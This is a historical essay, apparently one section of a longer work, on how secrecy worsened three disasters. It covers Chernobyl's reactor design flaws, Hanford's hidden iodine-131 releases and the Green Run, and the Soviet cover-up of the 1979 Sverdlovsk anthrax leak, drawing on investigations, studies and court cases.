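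Knowing about the flaws could have made the most difference at this point, when the crew could have left the reactor shut down and given up the test. They were under pressure to go ahead because the next opportunity was a year away. They could weigh that delay against breaking a rule about keeping power even, but they didn't know they also risked losing the emergency shutdown.

By about 1 a.m. the operators had steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts, although the test plan called for at least 700. They changed the plan on the spot, continued, and soon switched on two more cooling pumps. No rule prohibited running at 200 megawatts, and the designers had never analyzed the reactor's safety at such low power. A small rise in power could now produce a great deal of steam, because the water entering the core was almost boiling. Someone who understood this and knew about the rods would have had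 strong grounds for stopping.

At 1:22:30 the computer stored the data needed to calculate the margin, but nobody in the control room had the result. After the accident, engineers used the data to calculate a margin of six to eight rods. An alarm set to go off at 15 rods could have warned the crew even if they did not know about the flaw.

The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. For more than half a minute the power held steady and nothing required the crew to intervene. Investigators have not established why the engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1:23:40. Three seconds later, alarms showed that power was rising too fast. A Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg concluded in 1991 that from about 12:30 a.m. the crew could probably not have used the emergency shutdown without damaging the core. If so, by the time the test began it was too late for an explanation of the flaw to help.

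### Two accounts of the same accident

Some Soviet specialists identified the flaws almost at once. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, blaming the design of the core. Eight days later Volkov wrote to the country's leaders. In June, Aleksandrov, whose institute had supervised the scientific work on the reactor, chaired two meetings of an official council that blamed the accident on staff errors alone. But *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) shows that the head of the investigation told the Politburo on 3 July that RBMKs were "potentially dangerous" and that rule-breaking did not fully explain the explosion.

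In late August, Soviet scientists presented their account to foreign experts in Vienna. They acknowledged the positive void coefficient, and their leader, Valery Legasov, admitted that the designers should have foreseen the need for more protection. But they called the main cause "an extremely improbable combination" of violations by the staff, and they did not mention the defect in the rods. The IAEA's advisory group worked with them on the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The group found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for another.

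When American researchers modeled the accident with the Soviet data, the simulated reactor did not explode. Others looked for a missing mechanism, and Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the shutdown rods had added reactivity. Soviet experts confirmed the effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987. Partial disclosure had therefore been enough for outsiders to find a flaw that the Soviet delegation had left out.

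The advisers revised their account in a 1992 report, INSAG-7, and withdrew several charges against the operators. No rule had banned running the reactor below 700 megawatts or using all eight pumps at once, and the chief engineer had authorized the crew to disconnect the emergency cooling system. The advisers now put more weight on the reactor's design and on what they called a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. They called it "reprehensible" that the rod defect had gone uncorrected for so long.

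INSAG-7 still judged the operators very severely for breaking the 15-rod limit and improvising when the test went wrong. It also left open what had triggered the surge. In three Soviet computer models, the rods shifted power to the bottom of the core, but estimates of the surge ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting power. None of the models reproduced the alarms that sounded after three seconds. Dyatlov disputed other details, and in a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International he rejected the claim that fast coolant flow had made water boil at the bottom of the core.

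### How much secrecy explains

In *Producing Power* (2015), the historian Sonja Schmid examines operator error, reactor design and the failings of the Soviet system as competing explanations. Substantial evidence supports causes other than secrecy, starting with the choice of reactor. Planners compared three types for Chernobyl and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds. The ministries chose a gas-cooled reactor in 1968 but switched to the RBMK a year later because its equipment was easier to get.

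The designers then kept fuel in the core for longer to save money, which strengthened the effect of boiling. In an early draft, the absorbing part of the rods was 7 meters long, the full height of the core, but they shortened it to 5 meters. They also avoided sudden, complete shutdowns in most emergencies because losing a large station could disturb the grid. Cost and the demand for electricity are enough to explain these choices without invoking secrecy.

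Gaps in responsibility between the ministries are easier to document than rivalry. Each ministry was responsible for its own share of the work, but nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole. Regulation was also weak. Soviet rules required the designers to list every departure from the safety standards and get it approved. They listed none, and the regulators, one of which belonged to the weapons ministry, approved the design anyway in 1975. The IAEA found that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons the Americans had published from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

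Rule-breaking clearly contributed. Vitaly Abakumov, who was on shift at Leningrad during the 1975 accident, maintains that no serious accident would have happened there if the staff had followed the manual. But following the manual could not guarantee safety. Shteynberg's commission described how a reactor could reach the same dangerous state without anyone breaking the rules. A reactor could be running at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods when automatic controls cut its power to 200 or 300 megawatts. About an hour later, xenon could have reduced the margin to below 15. The manual then required a shutdown, which could itself have destroyed the reactor.

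The case for secrecy as a cause rests on the operators not knowing that a low reactivity margin could make the emergency shutdown increase the reactor's power. An honest account of the Leningrad accident, followed by proper training, could well have made them abandon the test after the power drop. They had already ignored a limit they knew about, but they thought it was there to keep the power even, and they trusted the shutdown button to stop the reactor safely if anything went wrong.

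It is less certain that a secrecy rule kept the fact from the operators. Officials concealed the real cause of the Leningrad accident and classified the 1982 accident at Chernobyl. Yet the IAEA attributes the operators' ignorance of the Leningrad accident to poor communication between organizations and does not cite a secrecy order. The designers knew about the rod defect and had proposed fixes, which they then neglected. Secrecy probably contributed to the 1986 accident, mostly by hiding what had happened at Leningrad, but the designers' inaction contributed more.

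Secrecy may also have made that inaction easier. The advisory group thought an independent review of the design would surely have exposed its flaws. But because the industry was secretive, few outsiders could have carried out such a review, and the industry's regulator was not independent. The designers had also inherited a belief from the military reactors that well-written instructions were enough to keep a reactor safe. Outsiders could hardly test that belief while the military record was secret.

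### Repairs that engineers had already proposed

Within about six weeks of the explosion, the authorities had a plan for the remaining RBMKs. Operators were to keep at least 30 rods' worth of margin, and normally 43 to 48. To weaken the effect of boiling, they were to add 30 fixed absorbers to each core, a number later raised to between 80 and 90. The plan also moved the upper stops so that the long rods always began 1.2 meters inside the core, which removed nearly all the water beneath their graphite. This change needed no new rods, and engineers had known of the problem since 1983.

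Larger changes took several years. Engineers installed redesigned rods with longer absorbing sections and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. In 1987 and 1988 they tested a separate fast shutdown system at Ignalina and Leningrad, with 24 rods that could enter the core in under 2.5 seconds. By 1991 every operating RBMK had this system. Control rooms also gained a display of the margin, and a new rule set 700 megawatts as the lowest power for steady operation.

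Engineers had proposed several of these repairs between 1976 and 1984, including longer absorbers and a fast shutdown system, so the delay was not due to a lack of technical knowledge. The disaster itself made the danger of doing nothing obvious to the people in charge. Foreign pressure does not explain why repairs began, because the first plan came more than two months before the Vienna meeting and a year before Soviet experts publicly confirmed the rod effect. In 1991, six of the oldest RBMKs still had no reinforced compartments to contain a radioactive release, and their owners were relying on closer inspection of the pipes.

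## Hanford: radioactive releases hidden from the people downwind

Hanford began making plutonium for American bombs in 1944. By 1957 it had released about 730,000 curies of radioactive iodine-131 into the air, nearly all through routine operations. Hanford's staff measured contamination on the surrounding land from the early years, but the families who farmed there learned its extent only after 1986.

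### How the iodine reached children

Iodine-131 forms when uranium splits in a reactor and stays inside the fuel until someone opens it. To extract the plutonium, Hanford's workers stripped off the fuel's aluminum jackets with sodium hydroxide and dissolved the uranium in nitric acid. Most of the radioactive products stayed in the liquid, but iodine bubbled out as a gas and went up a tall stack. It settled on pastures, where cows and goats ate it with the grass and passed it into their milk. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, needs ordinary iodine and absorbs the radioactive form as readily. Young children received the largest thyroid doses.

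Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so letting the fuel cool for longer is the simplest way to reduce a release. After *t* days, the fraction left is (1/2)^(*t*/8). Fuel cooled for 16 days keeps 25 percent of its iodine-131, while fuel cooled for 90 days keeps about 0.04 percent, roughly 600 times less.

Letting irradiated fuel cool for longer before processing delayed the plutonium. Heeb (1993), in *Iodine-131 Releases From the Hanford Site, 1944 Through 1947*, estimated that the plant released 685,000 curies of iodine-131 in those four years. The worst month was October 1945, with about 92,000 curies. Heeb's monthly figures put about 60 percent of the total after August 1945, when Japan announced its surrender, so the war accounts for less than half of the release.

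General Electric, which took over the plant in September 1946, asked for longer cooling times. The AEC refused, according to the Ninth Circuit's *In re* (2008), a federal appeals court ruling in the later lawsuits. But the AEC's advisers were also pressing for lower emissions. One panel concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate." In 1948 the head of a working group on stack gases wrote that, given the uncertainty about the risks, no limit above zero was satisfactory for the time being. Hanford began installing scrubbers, which removed about 90 percent of the iodine from the exhaust, and cooling times lengthened. ACHRE, a 1990s federal committee that investigated Cold War radiation experiments, found that by 1949 daily emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak.

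Despite the secrecy, people inside the program recognized the hazard and greatly reduced it without any public pressure. But most of the iodine had already escaped by 1949, and if the neighbors had known about the releases, they might have forced the program to act sooner.

### The Green Run

On the night of 2 December 1949, Hanford deliberately reversed these precautions. The United States had detected the first Soviet nuclear test three months earlier, and the Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants and estimate their output from the gases they gave off. It had already tried tracking Hanford's routine emissions by aircraft, but with the scrubbers running, the instruments stopped detecting them within two miles. In October the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric agreed to release a stronger plume.

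Workers dissolved "green" fuel, which had cooled for only 16 days, and left the scrubbers off. According to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), they recorded a release of about 7,800 curies of iodine-131, nearly twice the forecast. A 1992 recalculation put the release at about 11,000 curies. If the same fuel had cooled for 90 days and its gases had passed through working scrubbers, the recorded release would have been little more than one curie.

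The plan called for dry weather, light to moderate winds, and air layers that would carry the gas away at low altitude and dilute it before it reached the ground. Instead, the plume stagnated around Hanford for several days. Participants later disagreed about who had judged the weather acceptable. Jack Healy, of Hanford's radiation safety staff, said he had made the decision and recalled no pressure from the Air Force. Another official told GAO that the Air Force had made the decision and that the AEC had not wanted to proceed. Gizmodo's *The Secret 1949 Radiation Experiment* quotes a Hanford scientist who remembered that "we didn't want the release to be done then."

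After the Green Run, staff found iodine on plants at up to 400 times the level they considered safe for livestock over the long term, and in animal thyroids at up to 80 times the limit. Those limits assumed permanent contamination, so exceeding them for a few weeks was less serious than it sounds. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but wrote that his radiation staff would resist another such release. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments later estimated 0.04 fatal cancers among the 30,000 people exposed, so the Green Run probably killed nobody. It accounted for about 1 percent of the iodine Hanford released.

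The test also seems to have produced little intelligence. ACHRE found no mention of it in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work. A 1952 AEC report on how to detect plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine environmental surveys and mentioned the Green Run only in a list of times staff had used a certain instrument.

The AEC's 1950 report on the test remained entirely secret for almost four decades. Officials declassified most of it in 1989, after requests from the public, but did not acknowledge the test's intelligence purpose until 1993, according to Mark Goodman, who studied the releases. That year the Air Force was still withholding several passages. GAO's auditors read them and found no sign that the test had been, as some residents feared, a trial of a radiation weapon or an experiment on people. Officials released more of the report after inquiries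 from ACHRE.

ACHRE accepted that the government had good reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run, since the Soviet Union could have disguised its plants if it had known how the Americans were looking for them. Officials had warned the public before many atomic bomb tests, but ACHRE could not determine whether a similar notice would have been safe at Hanford.

### What the staff knew and why they gave no warning

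Scientists knew when Hanford opened that iodine-131 could harm people. Those who designed the process set a limit of one rad a day to the thyroid for people under continuous exposure. A person exposed at that limit would have received 100 rads in just over three months. Witnesses at the 2005 trial described that dose as the lowest that epidemiologists had firmly linked to thyroid illness.

In 1946 Hanford staff wanted to know how much radioactive iodine was getting into farm animals. Karl Herde, a biologist there, later described how two security agents drove him around farms in the Yakima valley and introduced him as "Dr. George Herd" of the Department of Agriculture. He told farmers he was testing an instrument that measured an animal's "health and vigor." While the agents distracted the owners, he held a radiation probe to the animals' throats. Herde explained that news of iodine across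 the region would have had a "tremendous public relations impact," and that other radioactive substances in the animals could have had military significance.

Sources disagree about whether the staff also knew about the danger from milk. ACHRE concluded that scientists did not understand in 1949 that iodine could reach people through milk, but worked it out soon afterwards. Healy thought Parker would have objected strongly to the Green Run had he known about the danger from milk. The Arms Control Association's *LOOKING BACK*, by a former Hanford activist and paralegal, states that managers knew about contaminated milk in the first year of operation and decided not to tell the public. Herde's visits show that by 1946 the staff knew to look for iodine in the thyroids of grazing animals, but not that anyone had considered the milk.

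The answer affects how much blame the managers deserve, but it matters less for judging how secrecy harmed the residents. Iodine-131 decays quickly, so a warning could have helped. Farmers could have fed their cows stored hay for a few weeks, or families could have bought milk from elsewhere. If Hanford's scientists had not yet thought of milk, an outside doctor or veterinarian with the same measurements might have.

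Officials had both security and public relations reasons for their silence. During the war General Groves forbade a practice evacuation because he thought it would destroy the project's security. In 1948 the AEC drafted a pamphlet on radioactive waste, and the Defense Department objected that describing Hanford's emission controls could help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. The AEC approved the pamphlet on 7 October 1949, without specific figures, to "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria." The meeting to plan the Green Run took place 18 days later.

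Officials kept the pollution of the Columbia River quiet for the same two reasons. In 1954 Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the river to fishing. He and others worried about the public reaction, and officials also feared that figures for the river would let someone calculate how much plutonium Hanford was making. Hanford published no measurements of contamination in the fish, and no warning about eating them, until many years later.

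### The documents and the dose estimates

In July 1985 *The Spokesman-Review*, a Spokane newspaper, ran a story about farmers near Hanford. One of them, Tom Bailie, told its reporter, "we're the Hanford downwinders," and the name remained in use. Local activists and other newspapers joined the search for information, but the reporter recalled in The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford's nuclear mission* that many of the monitoring records were still classified. On 27 February 1986 DOE released 19,000 pages covering 40 years of environmental monitoring.

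The pages showed that Hanford had released large amounts of radioactivity, but residents wanted to know how much had reached them. A panel of scientists recommended a study of doses and an assessment of whether the health effects could be studied. DOE gave the dose study, the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project, to a laboratory run by Battelle, which had long worked for DOE at Hanford. Critics objected to the conflict of interest. DOE then put the project under an independent panel that included representatives of three states, Native American tribes and the public, and later transferred management of the project to federal health officials.

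Heeb's team used reactor logs to calculate how much iodine each batch of fuel contained, and plant records to determine how long the batch had cooled before workers dissolved it. Where the records were incomplete or uncertain, the team ran the calculation 100 times with different plausible values. The totals ranged from about 616,000 to 775,000 curies. An earlier estimate was only 406,000 curies because it relied on monthly averages. The team had since found detailed plant records in a warehouse that nobody on the project had known about.

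Researchers could establish how much iodine-131 left the stack more easily than how much reached a particular child. Hanford had collected too few samples in the surrounding region to show where the iodine went, and according to the Arms Control Association, its scientists avoided some sampling because it might have alarmed the public. Researchers could not take the missing measurements later, because only a thousandth of the iodine-131 remains after 80 days and the documents came out decades after the releases. They had to model the wind, the fallout, the pastures and the milk supply instead.

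### A thyroid study that found no effect

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paid the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle to study whether the releases had affected people's health. The researchers chose 5,199 people from birth records, concentrating on those who had been small children when the releases were highest. They enrolled 3,440 of them, and doctors examined their thyroids without knowing their doses. If Hanford's iodine had caused disease, it should have been more common among people with higher doses.

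CDC's *HTDS Guide* to the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study reports that rates of thyroid cancer, benign nodules and underactive thyroids were about the same at every radiation dose. The researchers also found death certificates for 504 of the 527 people in the original sample who had died, and none gave thyroid disease as the cause.

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed a draft of the study. Its *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report* called the epidemiologic methods "exceptionally good" but identified one significant weakness, the uncertainty in the doses. The dose estimates depended on people's memories of the milk they or their children had drunk about 50 years before. Random errors in these estimates put some heavily exposed people in the low-dose group and some lightly exposed people in the high-dose group, which can hide a real trend.

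Some scientists argued that the statistical analysis had not properly allowed for these errors, and that doing so would make the results compatible with studies that did find harm. The researchers had tried to get around the problem by comparing people according to where they had lived and how much milk they drank, without using the dose estimates, and still found no increase. Downwinders also objected to how the researchers and CDC had presented the findings. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study* describes a protest letter signed by more than 22 representatives of citizen groups.

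The study is good evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed a small one. Its participants had received an average of 174 milligray, or about 17 rads, and 19 had thyroid cancer, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*. ACHRE had expected Hanford's early releases to cause about 1.6 thyroid cancers among 3,200 people. An increase of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance variation around 19 cases. Thyroid cancer clearly rose after Chernobyl, but tens of thousands of children there had received more than 1,000 milligray, and many may also have had too little iodine in their diets, which raises the risk. CDC considers a study of children exposed to fallout from the Nevada bomb tests the closest comparison. That study found more thyroid tumors when researchers counted cancers and benign nodules together, but no clear increase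 in cancer alone.

Many residents were unlikely to accept reassurance from the government. Bailie told ACHRE about a "death mile" near his farm where, he said, every family had thyroid problems, cancer or handicapped children. ACHRE doubted that any federally funded study, however careful, could persuade people like him after so many years of concealment.

### The lawsuits

In August 1990, soon after the project published its first dose estimates, the first group of downwinders sued DuPont, General Electric and the other companies that had run Hanford. The federal government agreed to cover the companies' costs. At one point there were as many as 5,000 plaintiffs.

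The companies argued that they had stayed within government limits. The appeals court ruled that Hanford's early limits were internal guidelines without the force of law, and that no federal emission standard had existed. It also rejected the companies' claim to immunity as government contractors and held them strictly liable, so the plaintiffs had to prove that Hanford had caused their particular illnesses but not that the companies had been careless.

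The missing measurements hurt the plaintiffs most when they had to show how much Hanford had raised their risk of disease. After the companies challenged the plaintiffs' scientific experts in 1998, the trial judge excluded all of the experts' testimony, according to the University of Washington Libraries' *Hanford Litigation Office records*, an archive from the plaintiffs' side. He dismissed plaintiffs who could not show that Hanford had doubled their risk. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2002, and a new judge arranged a test trial of a few cases to encourage a settlement.

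Six plaintiffs went before a jury in 2005. None had received more than 100 rads, and many had received less than 40, a range for which their experts had to extrapolate from higher doses. The jury awarded $227,508 and $317,251 to two people with thyroid cancer and rejected the claims of three with underactive thyroids. It could not agree about the sixth, who lost before a second jury. In 2008 the appeals court upheld the two awards but found errors in the rulings on evidence and reversed the judgments against three of the others. By then the case had cost the federal government more than $70 million, according to the Arms Control Association.

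King (2015) reported in *Hanford 'Downwinders' Case Ends After Decades In Court* that the last of the roughly 3,000 remaining plaintiffs settled or dropped their claims in October 2015. The settlements are confidential. The Spokesman-Review's *Hanford downwinders legal battle is closing* gives an earlier offer of $150,000 for thyroid cancer, $40,000 for an underactive thyroid and $10,000 for nodules, each only above a certain dose. A lawyer for many of the plaintiffs said they "were never fairly compensated."

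Hanford's workers are still fighting for compensation. In 2018 Washington State told its agencies to presume that work at Hanford had caused certain cancers and lung diseases, which spares sick workers much of the burden of proof that defeated the downwinders. *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* (Giordano and Block, 2026) reports that DOE has nevertheless filed more than 500 appeals against workers and their survivors and spent nearly $12 million on outside lawyers and expert testimony. DOE has not recommended approving any of the 102 new claims workers have filed since 2023.

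## Sverdlovsk: a false explanation for an anthrax leak

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. At least 66 people died. Whereas officials at Hanford had told nearby residents nothing, the authorities in Sverdlovsk blamed infected meat, and Soviet officials repeated that explanation abroad for more than a decade.

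### A weapon banned by treaty

Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, caused by the bacterium *Bacillus anthracis*. In dry conditions the bacterium forms hard-walled spores, which can survive in soil for decades. People usually catch anthrax through a cut while handling an infected animal and develop a sore that heals. Eating infected meat or breathing in spores is more dangerous. Inhalational anthrax begins like flu. Several days later the patient becomes short of breath and fluid collects in the chest, and by then death is hard to prevent. Antibiotics can save people who get them early.

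Several countries made weapons from anthrax spores because the spores store well and drift on the wind. The United States made such weapons and tested biological agents in the open air until President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It allowed research on defenses such as vaccines and did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons program.

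Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, an article by scientists who studied the outbreak, reports that the military founded the laboratory outside Sverdlovsk in 1949. Within 15 years the city had grown around it. In the 1960s the Ministry of Defense equipped it to make anthrax spores by the ton. The laboratory stood inside Compound 19, a military base that also housed about 5,000 people. An army base, a neighborhood of small houses and a ceramics factory lay to the south.

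The weapons program at Compound 19 was illegal, so the Soviet Union had more to hide than Hanford's managers, who could admit after the war that their plant made plutonium and keep only the details secret. Soviet officials kept the very existence of the weapons work secret. A public warning about airborne anthrax would have led people to ask where it came from, and foreign governments could have used the warning as evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

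### The missing filter

Investigators are more confident about where the spores came from than about how they got out. The usual explanation is a missing air filter. Its best-known source is Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, which developed Soviet biological weapons behind a civilian front. He described the accident in a book after moving to the United States. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* notes that he relied on what he had heard from colleagues and that he dated the leak to 30 March.

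Scientific American gives a fuller account, based partly on interviews with people who worked in the city or knew staff at the laboratory. The plant dried the spores and ground them to a fine powder, and a series of filters cleaned the exhaust air. On 2 April, while the dryers were off, the day crew removed two filters to check them. They later claimed to have told the operations center not to use the affected dryer. The night crew started it, and another filter clogged and burst. A worker noticed the pressure change immediately, but the crew needed three hours to shut the process down.

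The story is plausible, but it is only testimony, and no foreign investigator has ever entered Compound 19 to check it. Alibek's date for the leak, 30 March, is too early, because several victims first came to the area on 2 April. A night-shift leak is also hard to reconcile with the wind and the victims' movements, which point to the daytime. If the story is true, the leak began because one shift failed to pass a message to the next, which can happen in any factory, and nothing in the story suggests that a secrecy rule caused it.

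### What the doctors knew

Scientific American writes that the compound's commander reported the leak to the Ministry of Defense, which told him to keep quiet. Hospital officials were told only to prepare for some kind of infectious disease, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

The first victims fell ill on 4 April. Local doctors had to work out the cause themselves, and a laboratory confirmed anthrax on 11 April. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that from 12 April the city sent most suspected cases to one hospital, where doctors treated them with penicillin and other drugs. Medical teams gave tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients' households. In mid-April clinics in the worst-hit district began offering a vaccine, and about 80 percent of the 59,000 eligible people received at least one dose.

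Other measures targeted the wrong cause. The teams disinfected kitchens and tested meat, police shot stray dogs, and officials at highway checkpoints burned uninspected meat arriving from the south. A leaflet dated 18 April mentioned that anthrax could affect the lungs, but its advice was about sick animals, meat, milk and strays. Fire brigades also washed trees and the outsides of buildings, even though the disease was supposedly spread by food. The KGB later confiscated the hospital and public health records.

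### Why scientists believed the meat story

In early 1980 a Russian-language émigré magazine in Frankfurt reported that an explosion at a military site had released anthrax and killed about a thousand people. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), American analysts then reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. In March the United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government answered that people had eaten meat from infected animals.

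Parts of this answer were true. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and animals had died of it south of the city that April. Soviet physicians later added details, which the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson summarized for American scientists in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988). The physicians blamed a 29-ton lot of bone meal, used as animal feed. They said workers at the plant that made it had kept no record of sterilization times and had moved raw and treated material in the same wheelbarrows. Almost no children fell ill, which the physicians attributed to families saving scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work and to schools serving only inspected meat.

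Meselson had long campaigned against biological weapons and held a security clearance. When the CIA asked him to examine its evidence in 1980, he was skeptical. American analysts believed that inhaled anthrax would kill people within days. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, so they supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from cattle infected by the leak. But their reports contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax, which made Meselson doubt the sources. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual.

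Meselson also had reason to distrust such American accusations. During the 1980s he helped discredit the claim that Soviet allies were attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain". The samples turned out to be the droppings of jungle bees (Wade, 1994, *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*).

In 1986 Meselson questioned four of the Soviet physicians in Moscow, and in 1988 he helped bring a Soviet delegation to the United States. Its members spoke to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists and showed autopsy photographs of bleeding sores in the intestines. Meselson called their account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. He wanted the U.S. government to review its own version, but also wanted the Soviets to release tissue data and allow interviews with survivors.

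Nobody outside the Soviet Union could yet make those checks. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, the KGB had the records, and the visiting physicians chose which photographs to show. Doctors can rarely tell from symptoms alone whether anthrax entered through the lungs or the gut. The US government had also classified most of its evidence, so independent scientists could not properly examine the American case. Meselson should not have found the meat story so convincing, but he was right that neither government had given outsiders enough evidence to settle the question.

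### The tissue samples and the map

Local pathologists had saved tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. They published their findings on 42 victims with colleagues from Moscow and the United States in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993). They consistently found bleeding and dead tissue in the chest lymph nodes that drain the lungs. Only nine victims had inflamed lymph nodes around the intestines, where infection from meat would be expected to show. Yet 39 had bleeding sores in the digestive tract, because bacteria had spread there through the blood. The photographs from 1988 could therefore have misled the audience even if they were genuine.

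Meselson's team was finally able to visit in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Without the hospital records, they worked from a list of 68 dead that officials had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones, the pathologists' notes and surviving hospital lists. They removed three people whose tissue tests did not support anthrax and added an unknown man whom the autopsies had identified as a victim, which made 66 deaths. The team also found 11 survivors.

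Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of the dead to find out where each patient had been in early April. Of the 66 patients the team could map, 57 had probably spent their days in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, and three others lived there. The strip ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

Some of the most useful evidence came from nine patients who lived and normally worked outside the affected part of the city. Five of them had attended daytime reserve training at the army base beside Compound 19. Diary notes in one household showed that the training began on the morning of 2 April. If the men breathed in the spores there, they were exposed no earlier than that morning.

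The researchers then compared the map with weather records from the airport. From 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. on 2 April, the wind blew from Compound 19 toward the south-southeast, along the strip. It seldom blew in that direction again that month. Livestock also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometers away. The first confirmed livestock deaths were on 5 April. Contaminated meat could hardly explain why people and animals fell ill along a straight line that matched one day's wind, though it could account for some of the cases individually.

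The date of the leak also explained why the deaths continued for so long. Victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after 2 April, and one who died fell ill about six weeks after that date. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that spores can remain alive in the lungs for weeks. The Americans had been right about the source of the outbreak, but inhaled spores could explain the later deaths without the infected meat they had suggested.

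### How much anthrax escaped

The size of the leak mattered legally because a release of a gram or less could have come from research the treaty allowed. Meselson and colleagues estimated the size from the death rate of roughly 2 percent among workers in a workshop at the ceramics factory, about 2.8 kilometers downwind. Their plume model implied that a man doing light work there would have inhaled about one in every 440 million spores released.

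The estimated size of the release depends on how many spores would kill 2 percent of the people who inhaled them. If 8,000 spores kill half of those exposed and people differ greatly in susceptibility, as one large monkey experiment suggested, nine spores would be enough. If instead the dose that kills half is 45,000 spores, everyone is equally susceptible and each spore acts independently, the figure is about 1,300. These assumptions give a release of between 4 billion and 600 billion spores, weighing between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

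The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated as much as 10 kilograms, at least ten thousand times more. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures. Later researchers used the outbreak to test models of the disease. *Sverdlovsk Revisited* (Wilkening, 2006) ruled out two models but could not rule out two others. *Quantitative Models of the Dose-Response and Time Course of Inhalational Anthrax* cautions that the case records, which investigators collected years afterwards, may contain errors, and that simple assumptions about the wind may have distorted the exposure estimates.

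The dispute matters less to the treaty question than it appears, because a plant that made tons of spores could still have leaked only a gram. Later Soviet documents and testimony from former program staff are better evidence of a violation.

Scientists also used the saved tissue to study the strain. In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016), Sahl, Pearson and colleagues recovered bacterial DNA from two victims, although only about 1.2 percent of the genetic material they read came from the anthrax bacterium. The bacterial DNA matched a natural strain and showed no sign of genetic engineering or antibiotic resistance.

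It is still unclear how many strains were involved. *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (1998) identified at least four types of anthrax among the samples. Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a Russian defense official, argued that year that a single military release could not have contained four strains. Sahl and colleagues found no mixture in their two specimens but could not rule one out in others. Several strains would also weaken the contaminated-meat explanation, since the Soviet physicians had said that samples from patients, meat and bone meal all contained the same one. Yevstigneyev also claimed that nobody at Compound 19 had fallen ill, but the official list of the dead includes five people who lived there.

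### Would a warning have saved lives?

The case list that Meselson's team published can be used to estimate the harm caused by silence about the leak. At least 21 people had died by the end of 11 April, the day the laboratory confirmed anthrax. At least 27 others who later died fell ill on 12 April or later. By then doctors knew the disease and had suitable drugs, but they did not know who had breathed in the spores.

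Giving antibiotics to patients' families made sense if the families had shared infected meat. With a map of the wind, doctors could have treated coworkers and neighbors instead. About 7,000 people lived in the main area at risk outside the military bases, and about 1,500 worked at the ceramics factory during the day. Treating them would have been a large task, but the city vaccinated several times as many people.

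The statistician Ron Brookmeyer estimated that antibiotics could prevent about 70 percent of anthrax cases if people received them within six days of exposure and took them for 60 days, according to Johns Hopkins Public Health's *Quick Antibiotic Response Key to Containing Anthrax*. This gives a rough idea of the possible benefit of early treatment in Sverdlovsk. The six days there ended on 8 April, before the laboratory had its result, so only the people who knew about the leak could have raised the alarm in time.

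That estimate is somewhat optimistic for Sverdlovsk, because the city would have needed enough pills for two months and many people might have stopped taking them once they felt safe. The vaccine reached the right district and may have prevented some late cases. Even so, an honest warning in the first days would probably have saved many of the victims, and one on 11 April could still have saved some. The evidence that secrecy worsened the harm is stronger here than at Hanford, where researchers could not establish how many people the iodine had made ill.

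### The treaty as a reason for silence

Kremlin papers from 1989 and 1990 show how the treaty affected later decisions. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), the journalist David Hoffman describes a December 1989 memo that recorded a decision to keep blaming natural causes. The following month, the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with it. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected, denying that there had been an accident and warning that an exchange would contradict Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

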